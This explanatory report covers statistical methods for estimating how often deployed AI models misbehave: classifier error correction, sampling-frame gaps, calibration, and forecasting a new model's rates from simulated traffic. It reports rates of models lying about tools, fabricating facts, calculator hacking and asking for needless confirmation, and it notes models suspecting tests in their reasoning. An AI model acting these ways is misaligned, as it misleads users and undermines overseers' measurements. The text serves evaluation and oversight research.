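OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote to its October 2025 figures, saying that its system has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of relevant conversations. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The post gives no false-positive rate. If the measured rate is 0.01%, as it is for messages with signs of psychosis or mania, a false-positive rate of 0.005% would mean that half the flags were wrong. To rule that out with 95% confidence, experts would have to confirm that 60,000 messages were harmless, and the system would have to flag none of them.

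Even a perfect correction for the classifier's errors only recovers the rate that experts would have reported if they had labelled everything, and experts make mistakes too. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. If each made independent errors at the same rate whatever the right answer, each would be right about 82% to 87% of the time. These were responses to people in serious distress, and experts would agree far more often on a random sample of chats about recipes and homework.

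*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a "golden set" of content, labelled by specialists, for comparing other labellers. The set deliberately over-represents rare and borderline content. On adult content, one configuration of Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 22.5 percentage points more violations than a single non-expert reviewer, but its false-positive rate was 47.7 points higher. Pinterest also runs the same model and prompt on an unchanged version of the set to detect technical faults, and on newly added items to check how well the labeller handles new content.

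Error rates measured on such a difficult set would be badly wrong for the Rogan–Gladen formula. To get error rates for the formula that apply to the platform's actual traffic, Dobi and colleagues send a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers, using the same sampling design as the main measurement.

Even so, Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate on its internal dashboards and monitors the error rates separately. It applies the correction when the estimated false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between model and human labels approaches the smallest change the metric is meant to detect. This keeps the main figure simple and avoids adding noise from a poorly estimated correction every day. However, at a measured rate of 0.145%, showing that the labeller is below the false-positive threshold takes about 21,000 harmless examples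 without a false positive.

An uncorrected series can also understate real progress. If the true rate in the running example halved to 0.025% and the labeller stayed the same, the measured rate would fall by only 16%, from 0.145% to 0.122%. A small rise in false positives also looks like a rise in harm. Dobi and colleagues therefore treat sudden increases as suspect. They relabel the same items and send specialists the violations that most affect the estimate. If the labeller caused the increase, they re-estimate its error rates and correct the affected days.

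## Which conversations does the log leave out, and does the rate hold for later traffic?

Neither expert checks nor sampling weights can correct for conversations missing from the sampling frame. A published rate therefore applies only to the frame, which can exclude much of the product's traffic.

Two OpenAI studies of ChatGPT leave out different traffic. Chatterji and colleagues studied how people use it, and Williams and colleagues measured misbehaviour.

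| Traffic | Chatterji and colleagues | Williams and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models | Excluded | Excluded |
| Workplace and education plans | Business, Enterprise and Education excluded | Enterprise excluded |
| API and Codex (OpenAI's coding tool) | Outside the study | Excluded |
| Users who give their age as under 18 | Excluded | Not stated |
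| Logged-out users | Excluded | Not stated |
| Deleted conversations, and deactivated or banned accounts | Excluded | Not stated |
| Temporary Chats and OpenAI employees | Not stated | Excluded |
| Conversations with file attachments | Not stated | Excluded |

Some of these exclusions protect privacy, while others have technical causes. Williams and colleagues left out attachments because their software could not process them. Chatterji and colleagues dropped logged-out users because their data included such messages only from March 2025 onward. Neither study reports what share of all messages the exclusions remove. Williams and colleagues say their rates best represent the filtered traffic, not ChatGPT as a whole.

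### Why removing banned accounts can lower the rate

Most exclusions could raise or lower the estimated rate, but companies ban accounts largely for misuse, so removing banned accounts from the log also removes misuse.

Suppose October's log has 10 million turns, of which 10,000 (0.1%) are harmful. By the end of November, the company has banned accounts with 20,000 of the 10 million turns, including 6,000 of the harmful ones. If a sample of October turns is drawn in December from the remaining accounts, the expected rate is 4,000 in 9.98 million, or about 0.04%. Even if the sample is random and correctly weighted, it leaves out the accounts with 60% of the harmful turns.

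The size of the error depends on when the company draws the sample. If it samples the whole year's log in December, it has had months to ban January's offenders but only days to ban December's. Misuse would then seem to rise over the year even if the true rate stayed the same. Removing banned accounts has less effect on failures that don't involve misuse, such as calculator hacking.

Researchers who collect social media posts also miss those that disappear before collection. *The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies* (2023) found that account suspensions were the main reason posts disappeared. In its datasets on non-controversial topics, potentially harmful posts were significantly less likely to remain available. It recommends collecting vulnerable data in real time. An AI company could label a random sample of conversations each day and, where its privacy rules allow,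 keep the labels after an account or conversation is gone.

### How far off could the rate be?

Let m be the share of all turns outside the frame, P₁ the rate inside it and P₀ the unknown rate outside it. The rate for all traffic is

P = (1 − m)P₁ + mP₀.

P₀ must lie between 0 and 1, so P lies between (1 − m)P₁ and (1 − m)P₁ + m, a range whose width is the missing share, m. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) credits the economist Charles Manski with proposing this kind of analysis in 1989. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), however, William Cochran had already used such bounds for surveys in 1953 but gave them up because they were often too conservative.

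Bounds that assume nothing about the missing turns are practically useless for rare harms. If the rate within the sampling frame is 0.05% and 20% of turns are outside the frame, the rate for all traffic could be anything from 0.04% to 20.04%. Labelling more turns from the frame would not narrow this range. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) stresses that this kind of uncertainty is fundamentally different from sampling error, which adds to it.

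A narrower range requires an assumption about the missing turns. If their rate is at most k times the rate in the frame, then

P ≤ P₁ × [1 + m(k − 1)].

With k = 10, the upper limit in the example is 0.14%. The analyst can also work backwards from a rate that would change a decision. For the overall rate to reach 0.1%, the excluded turns would have to be harmful six times as often as the others. Readers can then judge whether that is plausible for, say, Temporary Chats, which some people may choose because they don't want a record. To do so, they need the company to publish m, which it can usually calculate from message counts without reading any messages.

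The range also narrows if some turns are missing for reasons unrelated to harm. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) applies this idea to a study of HIV in Malawi, where some test results were missing because of careless data collection or because people had moved away. Suppose a server fault randomly deleted 5% of all turns, and the other 15% are missing because of users' choices or bans. The analyst can ignore the random losses, which leaves 15/95, or 15.8%, of the remaining turns unobserved. With k = 10, the upper limit falls from 0.14% to 0.12%.

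### Calibrating to known totals

A company often knows how many turns each product, country or language had, including turns it can't sample. *Calibration*, a method that Deville and Särndal published in 1992, adjusts the sampling weights to match such totals. If dᵢ is a turn's original weight and xᵢ lists its known characteristics, calibration looks for new weights wᵢ that satisfy

Σ wᵢxᵢ = the known totals

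and stay as close as possible to the original ones. A common measure of closeness, given in *Anchoring Convenience Survey Samples to a Baseline Census for Vaccine Coverage Monitoring* (2025), is Σ(wᵢ − dᵢ)²/(2dᵢ). If the characteristics simply divide the turns into groups, the result is poststratification: each group's weights grow or shrink by the same factor until they add up to the group's total.

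In this example, the company can sample only 6 million of its 10 million turns.

| | All turns | Turns in the frame | Harmful share in the frame | Weights multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app | 6 million | 4.8 million | 0.04% | 1.25 |
| Coding tool | 4 million | 1.2 million | 0.10% | 3.33 |

The rate in the frame is 0.052%. Calibration raises it to 0.064% because the coding tool has a higher rate and is under-represented in the frame.

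The calibrated rate is right only if the missing turns in each product are harmful as often as the turns in the frame. If they are harmful twice as often, the true rate is 0.097%, and calibration has removed only about a quarter of the error in the uncalibrated rate. *On valid descriptive inference from non-probability sample* (2018) gives the general condition. The part of the outcome that the calibration variables don't explain must average zero in the population and be unrelated to which units are in the sample.

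Good calibration variables therefore have to predict both harm and exclusion. *Weighting a Census as a Non-Probability Sample* (2026) corrects for people missed by Uruguay's 2023 census by calibrating to totals by age, sex and department. The stated justification is that these characteristics are associated with most social and economic outcomes. That assumption is harder to defend for an AI log. If someone uses a Temporary Chat because the request is harmful, the number of turns per product or language contains no information about that choice.

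Calibration can't correct for a group that is entirely absent from the sample, such as API conversations, so the company has to exclude that group from the stated population or use a bound on the rate.

Chatterji and colleagues' adjustment to daily message totals is a simple form of calibration. In their published message counts, they also applied the sample's results to excluded users. They estimated from the sample that 73% of messages in June 2025 were unrelated to work, then applied this share to all 2,627 million daily messages on consumer plans. If excluded users sent a fifth of those messages and only 60% of theirs were unrelated to work, the correct share would be 70%.

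A sample can also have gaps inside the frame, for example if an automatic grader fails on very long conversations. *Double-calibration estimators accounting for under-coverage and nonresponse in socio-economic surveys* (2019) calibrates twice, first to extend results from the units with data to the whole frame, and then to extend them from the frame to the whole population. Each step separately assumes that the missing units resemble observed units with the same characteristics.

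### Forecasting the next model's rate

Even a rate that covers all of October's traffic may not hold in December, particularly if the company has replaced the model. Williams and colleagues tested a way to forecast a new model's rates before its release, which they call *deployment simulation*:

1. Draw user messages uniformly from recent traffic with the old model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
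2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Grade the replies for each category of misbehaviour, and use the resulting rates as forecasts.
4. After the release, apply the same graders to real traffic and compare.

The 1.3 million conversations came from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Forecasts in 20 categories for each of the last three models gave 60 pairs of forecast and observed rates. The correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

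A high correlation is easy to get here, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. GPT-5.4's observed rates ranged from 2.2 to 322.3 per 100,000 replies. Across its 20 categories, the published figures give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that each rate was unchanged from GPT-5.2.

The formal test led to a similar result. The team scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the observed counts. The simulation did better than assuming an unchanged rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it was better). These are some of the largest differences, in cases per 100,000 replies:

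| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Confirmation hacking (asking for needless confirmation) | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the tripling of lies about tools almost exactly, but it forecast a sharp fall in fabricated facts, which became more common. Its forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, whereas assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of only 3.2.

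The simulation was the better forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Over all three releases, it correctly predicted the direction of 84% of these larger changes, which an assumption of no change can't do. However, a company doesn't know in advance which rates will change.

The simulation also did better than OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Where both methods applied, the simulation got the direction of 12 of 13 larger changes right, against 7 for the difficult prompts. It also did better on GPT-5.4's rates themselves in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The team doesn't treat that result as confirmatory because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

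### Was the traffic or the simulation at fault?

A forecast can be wrong because users' conversations change or because the simulation differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these two sources of error by also running GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. Comparing the rates from this run with GPT-5.4's real rates isolates errors in the simulation, and comparing them with the original forecast isolates the effect of different conversations.

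The largest errors came mainly from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast used conversations from December and January, and the comparison used conversations from March. The change in conversations between those periods therefore mattered less than the failure on calculator hacking suggests, but a factor of 2.5 is still far outside the usual margin of error. The team suspects the main problem was generating the replies with different software from the real product, which it has since addressed.

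OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports a more accurate simulation. When the company simulated GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own traffic, the median error was a factor of 1.2, and most errors were consistent with chance. This tested only the simulation, because the conversations came from the same deployment. To forecast GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, the company compared simulations of the two models so that shared errors would cancel out. It couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because the simulation had changed too much since then.

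OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), from April, forecast harassment violations in about 56 of every 100,000 turns. The June card forecast 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol but found no significant difference in harassment between the two models. That comparison could detect a rise in sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07%, so it would have detected a sixfold fall in harassment. Most of the gap between the two cards must therefore come from the traffic sampled or from how OpenAI measured violations, not from the new model.

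The April forecast also covers what the model itself would write, which can differ from what users see because OpenAI has other safeguards that can stop a reply. The company therefore expected the real rate of violations to be lower.

### Weeks as clusters

Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category, rates often vary more within a deployment than between deployments. For the categories with the most variation (above the 75th percentile), the change between deployments was larger. They left GPT-5.4 out of this comparison because its data covered too little of its deployment.

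Some of the week-to-week variation within deployments is chance, because weekly counts of rare misbehaviour are small. To the extent that the variation is real, weeks act as clusters when estimating the rate in later use, because all turns in a week share that week's news, product changes and system prompt. A sample from a single week has only one cluster, so it can't show how much weeks differ, however many turns the company labels.

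Suppose the long-run rate is 50 per 100,000 turns, and weekly rates vary independently around it with a standard deviation of 15. The company labels 100,000 turns, either all from one week or 10,000 from each of ten weeks.

| Standard error, per 100,000 turns | One week | Ten weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Usual formula for independent turns | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| For the long-run rate | 16.6 | 8.5 |
| For the rate in one later week | 22.4 | 17.2 |

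Spreading the same number of labels over ten weeks halves the error in the estimated long-run rate. It helps less with predicting a particular week, because that week will have its own deviation of about 15.

If rates drift steadily instead, older weeks predict later rates poorly, so the company should rely on recent ones. Williams and colleagues drew their conversations from long periods to cover seasonal differences, but later concluded that using only the most recent traffic might have been better. A company that labels a small random sample every week can see which pattern fits its traffic.

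Part of any drift in the rate comes from changes in what people use the system for. In Hicke and Tomlinson's data, text generation rose from 6.1% of Bing Copilot tasks to 11.6% within six months, mainly because newer users had different habits. If text generation had a hypothetical harm rate of 0.5% and all other tasks 0.05%, this shift alone would raise the overall rate by about a third, from 0.077% to 0.102%. The company could correct for the shift by calibrating an old sample to the new mix of tasks, if the rate within each type of task had not changed.

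### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't sample private logs, so Williams and colleagues also tested their method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write new final replies to 100,000 WildChat conversations. The resulting rates differed from the real ones by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

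In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models. In 95% of cases, the WildChat rate was within a factor of about 11 of the real one. An estimate of 20 per 100,000 could therefore mean a real rate from about 2 to 220 per 100,000. This precision is enough to distinguish common failures from very rare ones, but not to show that a rate is below a particular limit.

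The WildChat conversations were also two to three years older than the traffic they were used to represent. About two-thirds of those in the sample had at most two user messages, and in 3% the user only said hello.

These conversations contain little of the tool use and few of the long tasks typical of agents. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors for the six categories of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools, were about 37 times as large as those for the others. This figure is hard to interpret because they also report that estimates were off by an average factor of only 3.6 across all eight misalignment categories, including these six. They must have calculated the two numbers differently, and a few very large misses could explain the 37. The real rates in this test came from ChatGPT, which has far less agentic use than Codex, so WildChat could be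 an even poorer substitute for a coding tool's log.

Private data on agents also have gaps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on 54,218 tasks that its employees had given Codex. It includes only tasks that used a tool and whose files and conversation OpenAI could reconstruct. A grader flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 tasks for GPT-6 Astra and 73 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that these results don't directly measure safety outside the company, because customers use Codex differently.

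GPT-6 Astra's reasoning also mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the simulated rate will be too low. Excluding tasks where either model showed such suspicion hardly changed the comparison: GPT-6 Astra had 57% fewer serious flags instead of 53%. This supports the ranking of the two models, but not using 34 in 54,218 to forecast the rate in customers' work.

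Sheahan and Carroll used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies, but they could compare their estimates with production rates only for OpenAI's models. Nobody outside the other three companies can check a WildChat estimate for their models against real traffic. WildChat's users were talking to older OpenAI models, and Williams and colleagues note that the dataset may therefore predict how OpenAI's models behave better than it predicts how competitors' models behave.
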